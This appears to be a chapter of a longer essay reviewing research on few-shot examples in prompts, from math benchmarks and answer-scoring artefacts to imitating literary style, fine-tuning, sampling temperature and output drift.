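In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, giving the examples random labels lowered early models' accuracy by no more than about 5 points. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered it by 3 to 16 points in several models. Replacing the labels with random English words also substantially lowered accuracy in some models.

Random labels don't follow any rule, so the small drop doesn't show whether a model can learn one from examples. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues reversed the labels instead, marking every positive review in the prompt negative and every negative one positive. Small models mostly kept labelling reviews in the usual way. The largest models followed the reversed labels and scored well below 50% against the true ones. Larger models can evidently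 learn a rule from examples even when it contradicts what they learned in training.

More examples make it easier for a prompt to supply information that the model lacks. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2024) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro hundreds or thousands of examples. When the labels were reversed, the model did badly with few examples, but with enough of them it applied the new rule almost as accurately as the normal one. Its translations into Kurdish, a language with relatively little text online, also kept improving as the researchers added sentence pairs.

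On competition mathematics, however, prompts with many problems and no solutions often did as well as prompts that included human-written solutions, or better. The problems were apparently enough to show what kind of work the task called for, and the model could already apply the methods.

### Eight examples against none

*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether worked examples still help newer models. It used post-trained models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, along with Ministral-8B and two older models. The models solved the 1,319 problems in GSM8K and 5,000 harder ones from MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems. Every prompt, including those without examples, specified the method (reason step by step) and the format (put the final answer in a box).

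The researchers usually supplied eight examples and tried seven ways of choosing them. One method picks examples at random, and another picks the closest matches to the question. A third favours problems with more reasoning steps, a fourth favours variety, and a fifth balances variety against relevance to the question. The last two select whole sets of examples rather than judging each one separately.

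The stronger models usually did as well or better with no examples, whichever method the researchers used. Changing the number of examples rarely helped. Two models scored higher on GSM8K with four or six long-reasoning examples than with none, but only by about 0.2 percentage points. On MATH, nearly every set of examples lowered the score. Examples helped weaker models, including the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and the older Llama 2 and Qwen models with 7 billion parameters.

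Cheng, Pan and colleagues conclude that strong models tend to ignore the examples. Replacing half the words in the examples with "XXX" usually made little difference to accuracy, and the attention heads they examined gave the examples little weight.

But another of their results suggests that the examples did affect the output. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, got 183 GSM8K problems wrong without examples and 182 wrong with eight. Only 91 problems were wrong both times. If the examples had made no difference, the mistakes should have been mostly the same. The examples probably changed how the model approached many problems, helping about as often as they hurt.

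### When a format gain looks like better reasoning

Researchers score thousands of solutions with a program that extracts the final answer from each one. If the program searches the wrong part of a solution, examples can raise the score just by showing the model where to put its answer. They probably would have raised Llama's score this way on the fake-news test *LiveFact*.

Cheng, Pan and colleagues found this error in two widely used testing tools, which took the last number in a GSM8K solution as the answer. If a model put 18 in a box, as instructed, and then added that the sum covers 7 days, the tools would read the answer as 7. Examples appeared to help under this scoring, but when the researchers corrected it to use the boxed answer, the prompt without examples scored higher.

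In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show how large the distortion can be. GSM8K's own solutions end with four hash marks and a number, and a common scoring rule looks for that pattern. They scored each of the model's solutions with this rule, then again by asking the model to state its final answer as a number. The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with randomly chosen examples from the dataset.

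| Examples | No valid answer under the rule | Score under the rule | Score when asked for the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.5% | 3.0% | 86.9% |
| 2 | 82.4% | 14.7% | 85.8% |
| 4 | 39.9% | 52.8% | 87.6% |
| 8 | 16.1% | 72.9% | 86.4% |
| 16 | 4.6% | 81.1% | 84.5% |

The model's solutions were slightly better with one example than with sixteen. The extra examples taught it to write the hash marks, so under the scoring rule it appeared to go from hardly able to do arithmetic to competent.

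### Better examples and worse ones

Pushkin and colleagues also compared human-written example solutions from GSM8K with correct solutions that each model had written itself after the prompt "Let's think step by step". They tested three post-trained models from 2024 with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Mathstral specialises in mathematics, Qwen2.5 is a general model with good reasoning scores, and Llama 3.1 had no special training in reasoning.

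| Prompt | Mathstral | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 83.8% | 88.6% | 67.3% |
| "Let's think step by step", no examples | 86.1% | 90.9% | 81.4% |
| Eight human-written examples | 73.0% | 86.4% | 79.8% |
| Eight examples by the model itself | 85.5% | 91.5% | 82.0% |

The human-written examples helped Llama, which had the most room to improve on when to show its working. In one problem about mixing fruit drinks, Llama answered 16 litres straight away, then calculated the correct figure of 15, and then gave an argument for returning to 16. But the step-by-step phrase helped Llama slightly more than the examples did.

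Mathstral's score fell by almost 11 points when the prompt included the human-written solutions. Pushkin and colleagues attribute the drop to the model having to adapt to a foreign style and format. Qwen's results provide some support, because its score with four examples fell from 87.6% to 82.8% when an instruction to follow the dataset's answer format was added. GSM8K's solutions are also short, and a model that imitates them may skip steps it would otherwise have written. Either explanation fits the earlier prediction that unsuitable examples can hurt post-trained models more than good ones help.

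The quality of the examples mattered in both studies. Cheng, Pan and colleagues replaced the ordinary solutions with ones by stronger models, Qwen2.5-Max and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The models being tested generally scored higher with these examples than with the ordinary ones. They scored about as well with no examples, though in a few cases the new examples did improve on that. The comparison doesn't isolate quality, since the solutions also differed in length and style.

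Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2022) found in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* that reordering the same few examples in an early model's prompt could move its classification accuracy from near the best published result to near chance. It is therefore risky to judge the value of examples from a single ordering.

### Examples and reasoning models

Reasoning models already write long solutions before answering, so the formula predicts that examples will help them little. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek, 2025) reports that few-shot prompts consistently lowered the performance of DeepSeek's reasoning model, and recommends describing the problem and the desired output format instead. *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) reports that examples also hindered OpenAI's first reasoning model on medical questions.

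*From Harm to Help* (2025) tried to make examples useful to these models again. It found that adding more examples lowered accuracy, even when the examples had excellent solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. Sometimes the model treated a new problem as if it were the one in the example and copied steps that didn't apply. At other times it failed to extract a strategy it could use on other problems. The paper's method has the model turn the examples into general advice, then use that advice to solve the new problem. This was more accurate than answering directly. But it departs from the original idea of an exemplar, because the model reads notes about good work instead of continuing a sample of it.

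### What developers now advise

OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, written for its o3 and o4-mini models, recommends trying a prompt without examples first and adding a few if the requirements are complex. It warns that examples may produce poor results if they don't closely match the instructions.

For a later model, OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* recommends removing repeated instructions and examples. In some of OpenAI's own coding tests, shorter system prompts raised scores by roughly 10 to 15% and used 41 to 66% fewer tokens. Those prompts also had fewer instructions and simpler tool descriptions, so it is unclear how much removing examples contributed. The guide advises developers to keep examples that express a product requirement or correct a measured problem.

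Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers the company's current models, is more favourable to examples. It calls them one of the most reliable ways to control format, tone and structure, and says a few good ones also improve accuracy. It adds that worked examples influence the model's private reasoning, and suggests presenting each as a problem, a method and an expected answer. But it also says that asking the model in general terms to think thoroughly often works better than giving it a step-by-step plan written by a person, because the model's own reasoning is frequently better. A detailed solution written by a person could have the same drawback.

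Google Cloud's *Include few-shot examples* likewise recommends examples mainly for controlling format, phrasing and scope. It advises always pairing examples with clear instructions and warns that too many examples can make the model follow them too closely. Companies' advice is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, but some of it concerns models much newer than any in the mathematics experiments.

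### Where examples still pay

Examples help most when a good answer depends on something the model can't work out from the request. Google Cloud describes a program that needs product details with lower-case labels. Without an example, the model capitalises the labels, which is just as sensible but would break the program. An instruction would also work here, and software can now enforce many formats. Anthropic recommends such software for output that has to fit a fixed structure, and says newer models can follow complex structures when told to.

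An unfamiliar way of working is harder to convey by instruction. *EffiReason-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested a method in which the model outlines its solution and then fills in each part. With no examples, this method scored 70.1% on GSM8K with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, compared with 90.6% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. As the number of examples rose from one to twelve, the outline method improved until it came close to ordinary reasoning. On commonsense questions, it overtook ordinary reasoning with four or more examples. Ordinary reasoning changed much less, since the model could already do it without examples.

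Examples are also useful for showing a model house conventions. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* includes a prompt for a team that writes its JavaScript variable names with underscores, as in "first_name", where most programmers would write "firstName". The prompt states the rule and shows a line of code that follows it. For OpenAI's newest models, *Using GPT-6.2* asks developers to describe their conventions in words, but for visual design it suggests a reference image, which can convey details that are hard to describe. For text, Anthropic similarly recommends examples when requirements are subtle and hard to express through description alone.

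On some tasks, the right answer depends on a standard that other people have set. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested how well models draw conclusions from rules with exceptions, such as the rule that birds fly. It reports that examples raised the accuracy of Claude 3 Haiku by 25% and an early GPT-4o by 16%, perhaps by showing that a conclusion could count as correct without being certain. Most of the strongest models hardly changed, and Claude 3 Opus did 7% worse.

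Sarcasm is a similar case, because the correct label depends on what the labellers considered sarcastic. *TextReasoningBench* (2026) gave the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 four examples for each of several classification tasks. When the model answered immediately, the examples raised its score by 7.8 points on sorting news by topic and by 10.3 points on detecting sarcasm. When it reasoned first, they added only 1.1 points on news but still 10.1 on sarcasm. Reasoning largely replaced the examples on news because the model could work out the topics for itself, but it could not work out what the labellers counted as sarcasm.

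## Can samples of fine prose make a model write well?

In the main experiment on literary prose, models with 20 sample passages in the prompt still wrote worse than trained writers, according to readers with the same training. A model wrote better than the writers only after fine-tuning on each author's books. The sarcasm case gave reason to expect more from the samples, because examples helped there by showing the model a standard that is hard to put into words, and good prose depends on such a standard even more.

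### Fifty authors, imitated by people and models

For the comparison of AI models with trained writers mentioned earlier, Chakrabarty and colleagues chose 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Marilynne Robinson, and picked a published passage of up to 450 words by each. They asked 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes, as well as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to write a passage with the same content and style without seeing the original. The prompt contained 20 other excerpts by the author, a description of the author's style, and a detailed outline of the passage. The human writers had no time limit. This produced three human and three AI passages for each author.

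Readers saw two unlabeled passages, one by a human and one by an AI, and chose the better-written one. In a separate test, they also saw the original and chose the passage closer to it in style. The trained readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work. Another 516 readers had college degrees but no special training in writing.

For the fine-tuning test, the researchers bought the complete works of 30 of the authors, all living, and cut them into short excerpts. GPT-4o described the content of each excerpt. The researchers then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the descriptions back into the excerpts. They left the passage that copy would later have to imitate out of its training data. The fine-tuned models wrote from an author's name, a length and an outline, with no sample passages in the prompt.

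### What the odds ratios mean

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 75% chance gives odds of 3. An odds ratio divides one set of odds by another. In this study, it divides the odds that readers choose an AI passage by the odds that they choose a human one. If readers choose the AI passage with probability p, then

odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [(1 − p) / p] = (p / (1 − p))²

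The squaring makes readers' preferences look stronger than they were. A ratio of 1.87 means that readers chose the AI passage 58% of the time, though it sounds like a preference of almost two to one. The table gives each ratio with the matching share of choices.

| Readers and question | Samples in the prompt | Fine-tuned on the author |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, better written | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
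| Trained, closer in style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| General, better written | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |
| General, closer in style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |

Fine-tuning raised how often trained readers chose the AI passage from about a quarter of the time to slightly more than half. Their final preference on quality is uncertain, since the margin of error puts it between about 52% and 63%. Their judgment of style changed much more. General readers already preferred the AI's writing, and fine-tuning strengthened that preference.

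### How much did the samples help?

The experiment can't show whether the sample passages improved the models' writing, because every prompt contained them. It compares prompted models with people, and the samples could have helped a great deal while the models still wrote worse than trained writers.

The prompt also named the author, and a model may already have learned a famous author's style in training. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked recent models to identify who wrote a story without searching the web. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right author for 92% of stories by writers it had rated as well known to it, and for none of 91 stories by unknown writers. Recognising a style is easier than writing in it, and Opus 5.5 is much newer than the models in the prose experiment. Still, samples should add less when the prompt names an author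 whose style the model has already learned.

The problem was probably not too few samples. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026), another paper on imitating authors, reports trying up to 20 excerpts per author and getting the best results with five.

### Why did fine-tuning do better?

Fine-tuning took 583 times as many tokens as prompting on average, according to *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a companion paper on the same experiment. Yet the gain did not rise with the size of an author's body of work, which ranged from two books for Tony Tulathimutte to 22 for Haruki Murakami.

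The amount of text may still matter. Even two books contain much more than 20 short excerpts, so the comparison doesn't cover the range between a prompt and a book. The researchers also trained on the books of Murakami and three other prolific authors only once, but on everyone else's three times, which reduced the differences in how much training each model received.

The lack of a relationship with size fits the idea that fine-tuning helped partly by breaking GPT-4o's usual writing habits, which might not take many books. Training a model on one good author and asking it to imitate another would test this. If readers still found the writing better, the improvement in quality would not depend on learning the particular author, though the much larger improvement in style presumably would.

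The two conditions also differed in other ways. The prompted passages came from three models and covered 50 authors, while the fine-tuned ones came from one model and covered 30. Chakrabarty and colleagues also generated a new passage when a fine-tuned model left out part of the outline or copied from the original. They then had GPT-4o correct grammar, awkward constructions and inconsistencies in the fine-tuned passages. This editing was light, but it may have helped those passages in a close comparison of quality.

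The fine-tuning results also rest on only 30 AI passages, one per author, each compared with three human ones. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only one of the fine-tuned ones (3%). The quality results were fairly consistent across authors, though. When the researchers pooled all the readers, most of them general readers, the fine-tuned model's passage was preferred in more than half of the comparisons for 28 of the 30 authors.

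### The role of clichés

Trained readers were less likely to choose a prompted passage if Pangram rated it as more obviously AI-written. Chakrabarty and colleagues used mediation analysis to estimate how much of this link the density of clichés explained. Claude Opus 4.1 listed possible clichés in each passage, two of the researchers checked the list separately, and only the phrases that both accepted counted.

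Clichés accounted for 16.4% of the link between the detector's score and trained readers' choices in the prompted passages. After fine-tuning, they accounted for 1.3%, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reversed the preference by removing stylistic quirks such as clichés.

That conclusion is plausible, but the numbers support only a weaker version of it. Clichés and two other stylistic features together explained only about a quarter of the link, so most of what trained readers disliked was something else. The fall to 1.3% is also hard to interpret, because the detector rated almost all the fine-tuned passages as human, which left little for clichés to explain. And a passage full of clichés probably has other faults too, whose effects a mediation analysis can't fully separate from those of the clichés.

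If habits of this kind are the main problem, that helps explain why samples did not solve it. Twenty excerpts by Marilynne Robinson contain few clichés, but a model can imitate her long sentences and religious imagery and still use stock phrases.

### Supplying the content

Weak prose can also come from having little to say. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) studied this with a reward model that scores a passage's writing quality from 1 to 10. They trained it on about 1,000 AI-written paragraphs, a professional writer's edit of each, and scores for both versions.

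They built the reward model because ordinary language models were poor judges of prose. Across five collections of paired passages, the reward model averaged 74% accuracy at picking the passage people had preferred, while GPT-4o averaged 41%, worse than guessing. In one collection that paired AI passages with human ones, GPT-4o agreed with expert readers only 7.5% of the time. Putting five example judgments in the prompt corrected much of GPT-4o's bias and raised its average to 54%, but it was still not a good judge, and adding more examples brought no further gain.

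The reward model can also improve a draft. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu generated 20 edited versions of each draft and used the model to select the best. Professional writers ranked the selected version (average rank 1.58) ahead of a randomly chosen edit (2.09) and the original draft (2.26).

To measure the effect of content, the researchers wrote two prompts for each of 50 passages by award-winning authors. One summarized the passage in about 30 words, and the other gave 150 to 200 words of detail. With the summaries, the models' median scores ranged from 4.8 to 6.6. With the detailed prompts, the newest models tested (GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) reached about 7.0. Writing students who worked from the same details had a median of 8.6.

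The gap between students and models may be partly an artefact of how the reward model was trained. The researchers had retrained it on published human paragraphs, which they scored 10 or 7.5, so it may give text higher scores simply for seeming human. The comparison between short and detailed prompts avoids most of this problem, since models wrote both sets of passages. But the detailed prompts were often more than half as long as the passage, and they contained an accomplished author's decisions about what to include.

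Good notes may therefore improve a model's prose as much as a good sample does. The studies discussed here don't compare the two directly, and they serve different purposes. In the 50-author experiment, both the writers and the models had detailed outlines, so the results mainly concern how well they turned given material into sentences.

### Following an exemplar part by part

A sample can also serve as a template for factual writing. In *Writing Like the Best*, Liu and Chang (2025) had a model write about a new subject by following an exemplar on a similar one, such as an encyclopedia entry on a neighbouring district. For each sentence in the exemplar, their system replaces unclear pronouns, turns the sentence into questions, and substitutes the new subject's name. It then searches for answers, drops those with low model confidence, and writes a matching sentence from the rest. If the exemplar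 gives a district's name in Chuvash and the new district has no Chuvash name, the system leaves that detail out.

The table shows results for GPT-4 on Wikipedia entries. Another language model scored each text out of 5 for imitation (how well it kept the exemplar's structure and content) and adaptation (how well it fitted the new subject). The last column compares each text with the real entry.

| Method | Imitation | Adaptation | Sentences contradicting the real entry |
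|---|---|---|---|
| Change only the subject's name | 5.00 | 1.08 | 72% |
| Plain prompt | 4.52 | 2.44 | 46% |
| Plain prompt with search results | 4.46 | 2.78 | 31% |
| Part by part | 4.16 | 3.90 | 4% |

GPT-4 was already good at copying the form of the exemplar. It was worse at identifying which details no longer applied, and the part-by-part method helped mainly with that. Some of the gain came from more thorough searching, since the system looked up each question separately. For more uniform texts, such as reports of award ceremonies and satellite launches, a plain prompt with search results scored almost as high for adaptation (4.26) as the part-by-part method (4.30).

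This method suits university profiles and product descriptions, where readers want consistency. It would work poorly for stories, because following another story sentence by sentence produces copying that readers object to. Liu and Chang also assume that the exemplar is well written and close in subject, so their results don't show what happens with a weaker one.

### Newer models and ordinary writers

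The models in the 50-author experiment date from 2024, and better models might learn more from samples. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) tested six models available in January 2026, including Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.2. Each received three Amazon reviews by one person, about 2,100 words in total, and had to write a review of a different kind of product in the same style. The 100 reviewers were ordinary customers with unusually consistent styles.

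Gupta and Ishihara measured success with a program that places texts by the same person close together. Two reviews by one person were typically 0.20 apart, and two by different people 0.37 apart. They counted an imitation as successful if it was within 0.26 of the samples. Gemini succeeded 32.5% of the time, Claude 2.5%, and GPT 5.2 never. GPT 5.2's average distance was 0.45, so its imitations were on average further from the reviewer's style than another customer's review would normally be.

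Gemini's lead came largely from copying. With the simpler of two prompts, its 200 reviews contained 743 exact matches with sentences in the samples, or nearly four per review. A prompt that forbade copying only reduced the number to 690. Most of the other models reused fewer phrases than the reviewers themselves did, which is also a flaw because favourite phrases are part of a person's style.

This test measures likeness, so a review could be much better written than the customer's own and still fail. But a model has to pick up at least some of a sample's features to reproduce what makes it good, and these models picked up surprisingly little except by copying whole sentences. Anyone who judges a sample's effect by how similar the new text is should therefore check for copying first.

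Base models may follow a sample more closely. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had four versions of OLMo, a 32-billion-parameter model, continue real stories after reading the first part. The versions were the base model and the model after each of three stages of post-training. The stories came from *The New Yorker*, a series of guided workshops, and a website where anyone can publish. The first part of a story is almost an ideal sample, since it has the same author, subject and characters as the text the model must write.

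Human authors sometimes stay on one subject for several sentences and sometimes jump abruptly to another. In continuations of the *New Yorker* stories, a measure of this unevenness was 8% below the human level for the base model, 15% below after the first stage of post-training, and about 22% below by the end. Differences in style between the three sources of stories were also over 90% smaller in the fully trained model's continuations than in the human ones.

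This fits the earlier prediction that examples influence base models more than post-trained ones. But part of the first drop may have another cause, because the base model received only the story, while the other versions also received an instruction to continue it. A story that wanders aimlessly would also score highly for uneven movement, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean good writing.

### Whose judgment should count?

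Trained and general readers disagreed about the prompted passages partly because they were looking for different things. Chakrabarty and Dhillon compared the reasons that the trained readers and 131 general readers gave. General readers tended to praise writing that flowed well and was easy to follow. Trained readers wrote more about the narrator's point of view, the characters' motives and the effect of particular images, and they quoted lines in support more often. One general reader found the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace unbearably long, though Wallace was famous for very long sentences.

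Trained readers also agreed with one another more, so their judgments probably reflect something stable in the text. But all 28 lived in the United States, and nearly all had studied in similar programmes, which may have taught them to like the same things. They had also written the human passages, so although nobody judged their own, they were comparing AI writing with the work of people trained like themselves.

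General readers' preference is still meaningful despite their low agreement, because the average across 516 people clearly favoured the AI. Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a *New York Times* quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI passages to human ones. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) describes a study in which non-expert readers rated poems by GPT-3.5, an old model, above those of canonical poets for rhythm and beauty.

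Language models are a cheap but risky alternative to both groups. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, found that post-training made two small models more easily swayed by a story's length and by the order of the two stories being compared. The trained models also no longer reliably preferred a story to the same words in scrambled order when asked which was more creative. Larger models are presumably better, but GPT-4o's preference for AI writing is reason enough to check any automatic judge against people.

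General readers' preferences matter most for a product description or a newsletter, and a prompted model may already satisfy them without a sample. Trained readers are better judges of whether a model given a sample writes with its author's skill, because they can notice the choices that make the sample good. But even they can miss these choices in a quick comparison. In interviews after the experiment, one writer who had preferred AI passages admitted to "looking primarily for just readability". Passages of 450 words also favour polish over plot and character, which take much longer to develop.

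## What can a prompt not change?

In the literary experiment, researchers first gave the model prompts with twenty excerpts each, but trained readers preferred the AI's prose only after the researchers changed the model's weights. A better prompt might have narrowed the gap. Other limits would apply to any prompt. Some follow from mathematics, and others depend on how developers currently train and sample their models.

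### The weights stay the same

An example in a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so the model returns to its old behaviour when a request doesn't include the example. If a chat application saves a user's writing sample and inserts it before every request, the model seems to have learned the user's style, but the effect disappears once the application stops inserting the sample.

Prompting leaves the weights fixed, so it also can't erase abilities the model already had, as fine-tuning can. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) trained a small network to sort digits in ascending order, which it did correctly 91% of the time. After they fine-tuned it to sort in descending order, it was right 85% of the time on the new task and never on the original one. A bad prompt can spoil an answer, but deleting the prompt restores the model exactly.

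### The ceiling, and how chess models got past it

Under the mixture formula, exemplars can't raise a model's expected quality above the level it reaches when imitating the most skilled author it can. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result about training. If a model learns to imitate a group of experts perfectly, and each expert contributes equally on every kind of question, then answers sampled from the model are on average no better than the best expert's.

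The proof assumes that the program samples from the model's unaltered probabilities. A low temperature changes those probabilities, and a model can then outperform everyone it learned from, which Zhang and colleagues call transcendence. They trained 50-million-parameter models on Lichess games by players rated below a cutoff of 1000, 1300 or 1500. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, which in effect means always choosing the most likely move, the models with cutoffs of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. At ordinary temperatures, they did not exceed their cutoffs.

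A temperature τ below 1 replaces each probability p with one proportional to p^(1/τ), so likely moves gain at the expense of unlikely ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of weak players find the best move in some position and the other 60% divide equally among six blunders. A model that imitates them faithfully plays the best move 40% of the time at τ = 1, 73% of the time at τ = 0.5, and almost always at a temperature near zero. Lowering the temperature in effect takes a vote among the players, and the best move wins because more of them choose it than any single blunder.

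The vote fails when players share a mistake. If half of them make the same mistake, a model at low temperature makes it every time, which is worse than a faithful imitation that makes it half the time. Shared mistakes may explain why the model with the cutoff of 1500 never played better than the players in its training data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that the difference between players rated 1500 and 2000 is more than random errors. They support this with the finding that moves in common positions varied less in the datasets with higher cutoffs. They could measure this only for positions that occurred more than 100 times, which leaves out most of the middle of the game.

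The improvement came mainly from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. One would expect this if weak players often play reasonably and then blunder at a critical moment.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, found a much larger effect with facts. They invented a world of fictional people and places, and simulated 100 experts who each believed the truth about a random 20% of it and something false about the rest. A small language model trained on the experts' writings answered over 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer, but close to 20% with ordinary sampling. Unlike most real misconceptions, the simulated errors were independent of each other.

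Abreu and colleagues describe two further ways for a model to surpass its sources without relying on independent errors. Experts may write mostly about what they know, so a model that answers legal questions as lawyers do and medical questions as doctors do will beat any one of them on a mixed test. Each answer is still only as good as the best source for it, so the ceiling for a single request remains. A model may also combine facts that no single source had together. If one author knows who founded a company and another knows where that founder was born, the model may be able to say where the company's founder was born. Such an answer can exceed the ceiling because it is not a reweighting of anything an individual author would have written.

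The earlier invented example had a ceiling of 80%. Whether a low temperature could raise it depends on how the failures are distributed. If the model solves each problem on four attempts in five and fails differently each time, its most common answer will nearly always be right. Taking the most common answer gains nothing if the model always solves four-fifths of the problems and always makes the same mistake on the rest. An exemplar might help with the first kind of failure by making good answers the most common, but it is the low temperature that makes the model give them consistently.

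Voting is less promising for prose than for chess, where a move that few players would choose is usually a mistake. The best sentence in an essay may be one that few writers would choose, and the phrase most of them would choose next is often a cliché. Zhang and colleagues say their result shows the removal of errors and gives no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert's ability.

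### Does the effect wear off in a long piece?

An example of good work has the most influence when the model begins to write. After a few pages, much of the evidence about the author's skill is text the model wrote itself, so a weak passage could lower the level of skill the model infers and make further weak passages more likely.

In an ideal mixture, this can happen in a single run but not on average. Let w be the probability that an expert is writing. After a passage y, Bayes' rule changes w to w × p(y | expert) / p(y). The model produces y with probability p(y), so the expected new value is

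Σ_y p(y) × w × p(y | expert) / p(y) = w × Σ_y p(y | expert) = w

This is the martingale property again, applied to passages of text instead of coin flips.

In the invented example, four exemplars brought w to 93%. Suppose the model now writes two passages, each of which looks either skilled or ordinary. An expert's passage looks skilled 80% of the time and an ordinary author's 20% of the time, so each passage multiplies or divides the odds by four.

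| The next two passages | Chance of this | Probability of an expert afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Both look skilled | 60% | 99.5% |
| One of each | 32% | 93% |
| Both look ordinary | 8% | 46% |

Two ordinary passages cancel the effect of two exemplars, and expected success on the next problem drops from 77% to 53%. But this happens in only about one run in twelve, and small gains in the more common runs exactly offset the drop, so the average stays at 93%.

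If the quality of long outputs declines systematically, the assumptions must fail somewhere, most likely because the model imitates experts imperfectly. A model may recognise expert prose better than it can write it, as the film-rating experiments suggested for a different skill. Suppose its passages look skilled only 60% of the time when it continues as an expert, but it still judges them by the standard of real experts, whose passages look skilled 80% of the time. The average probability it assigns to an expert writer then falls from 93% to 89% after one passage and keeps falling, because by that standard its less skilled passages are evidence that no expert is writing. The running-sum experiments, in which errors in a model's own record led to more errors, could be an extreme case of this.

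The sampling settings matter too, because the derivation assumes that the program draws each passage with the probability the model gives it. If the program always takes the likelier kind instead, the model's estimate that it is an expert changes without any outside evidence. In the same example, a model at 93% writes only skilled-looking passages and its estimate rises, while a model at 46% writes only ordinary ones and its estimate falls.

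The exemplar's direct influence may also fade. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that removing the prompt barely changes the average probability the model gives to each token of an answer, if the answer is long enough compared with the prompt. The model spreads its attention over all the earlier text, so a short prompt gets a smaller share as the answer grows. But the theorem holds the answer fixed. In practice, an exemplar shapes the opening the model writes, and a skilled opening stays in the text and influences what follows. The theorem also doesn't establish how long the answer must be for any real model.

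Experiments show that real models drift, but they provide little evidence about quality. Falck and colleagues point out that small lapses accumulate. If a model departs from Bayesian behaviour with probability p at each step, the chance of at least one departure in m steps is 1 − (1 − p)^m, which is 63% for a 1% lapse rate over 100 steps. They also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on invented patient records, each giving a symptom and a diagnosis. After reading 80 records and generating 40 more, both models had departed from what a Bayesian would predict. To find out whether good writing gets worse over a long output, researchers would have to vary the exemplar and have readers judge passages from the beginning, middle and end.

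### Polish without correctness

A model can infer an author's quality only from the text. It can easily detect tidy formatting, a confident tone and specialist vocabulary, but it is usually hard to tell whether the author checked the figures. If a reliable author and an unreliable one would have written the same example, the model can't tell which of them wrote it.

Polish can therefore rise much more than accuracy. For illustration, suppose that 20% of authors write polished reports, and that these authors get a given fact right 50% of the time, while the others get it right 40% of the time. Without an exemplar, the expected accuracy is 42%. A polished exemplar that raises the probability of a polished author to 90% raises accuracy only to 49%. The report looks far better but is only slightly more accurate, and its errors may be harder to notice. Something similar seems to have happened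 with the detailed expert roles discussed earlier, which made answers look deeper but left their accuracy about the same.

Training makes the imbalance more likely. A model learns by predicting tokens, and the layout, title and year of an academic reference follow patterns found in millions of others. Whether the cited work supports the claim affects very few of those tokens. So a model can become good at continuing a scholarly text in the right form well before it can do so truthfully.

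This limit matters less when the model can check an example's content. In chess, the moves are the performance, so polished presentation can't hide weak play. The buggy solutions shown to Codex had the same layout as the correct ones, but the larger models still wrote worse code after seeing them, so they had detected a difference beyond layout. A stronger model can verify more of an example's content, so whether that content is correct should affect its output more. When a claim can't be checked from the text alone, such as the result of an unpublished survey, a true example and a well-made false one provide the same evidence.

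### Competing with the default answer

Post-trained models tend to give similar answers when asked the same question repeatedly, and exemplars have to overcome this tendency. In the mixture formula, the model's usual voice acts like an author with a very high prior. If the odds start at 99 to 1 against the exemplars' voice, and each exemplar multiplies the odds in favour of that voice by four, four exemplars raise its probability to 72%. The same four exemplars raised the expert's probability to 93% from a starting point of 5%.

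*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) measured how similar models' answers to the same request are. When 25 models each responded 50 times to "Write a metaphor involving time", the responses formed two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. The researchers also converted responses to various open-ended requests into lists of numbers that represent meaning, and compared them by cosine similarity, which is near 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical ones. For 79% of the sets of responses that one model gave to one request, the average similarity was above 0.8. Most of the similarity remained when they used a sampling method meant to increase variety, and they concluded that the problem has to be fixed in training.

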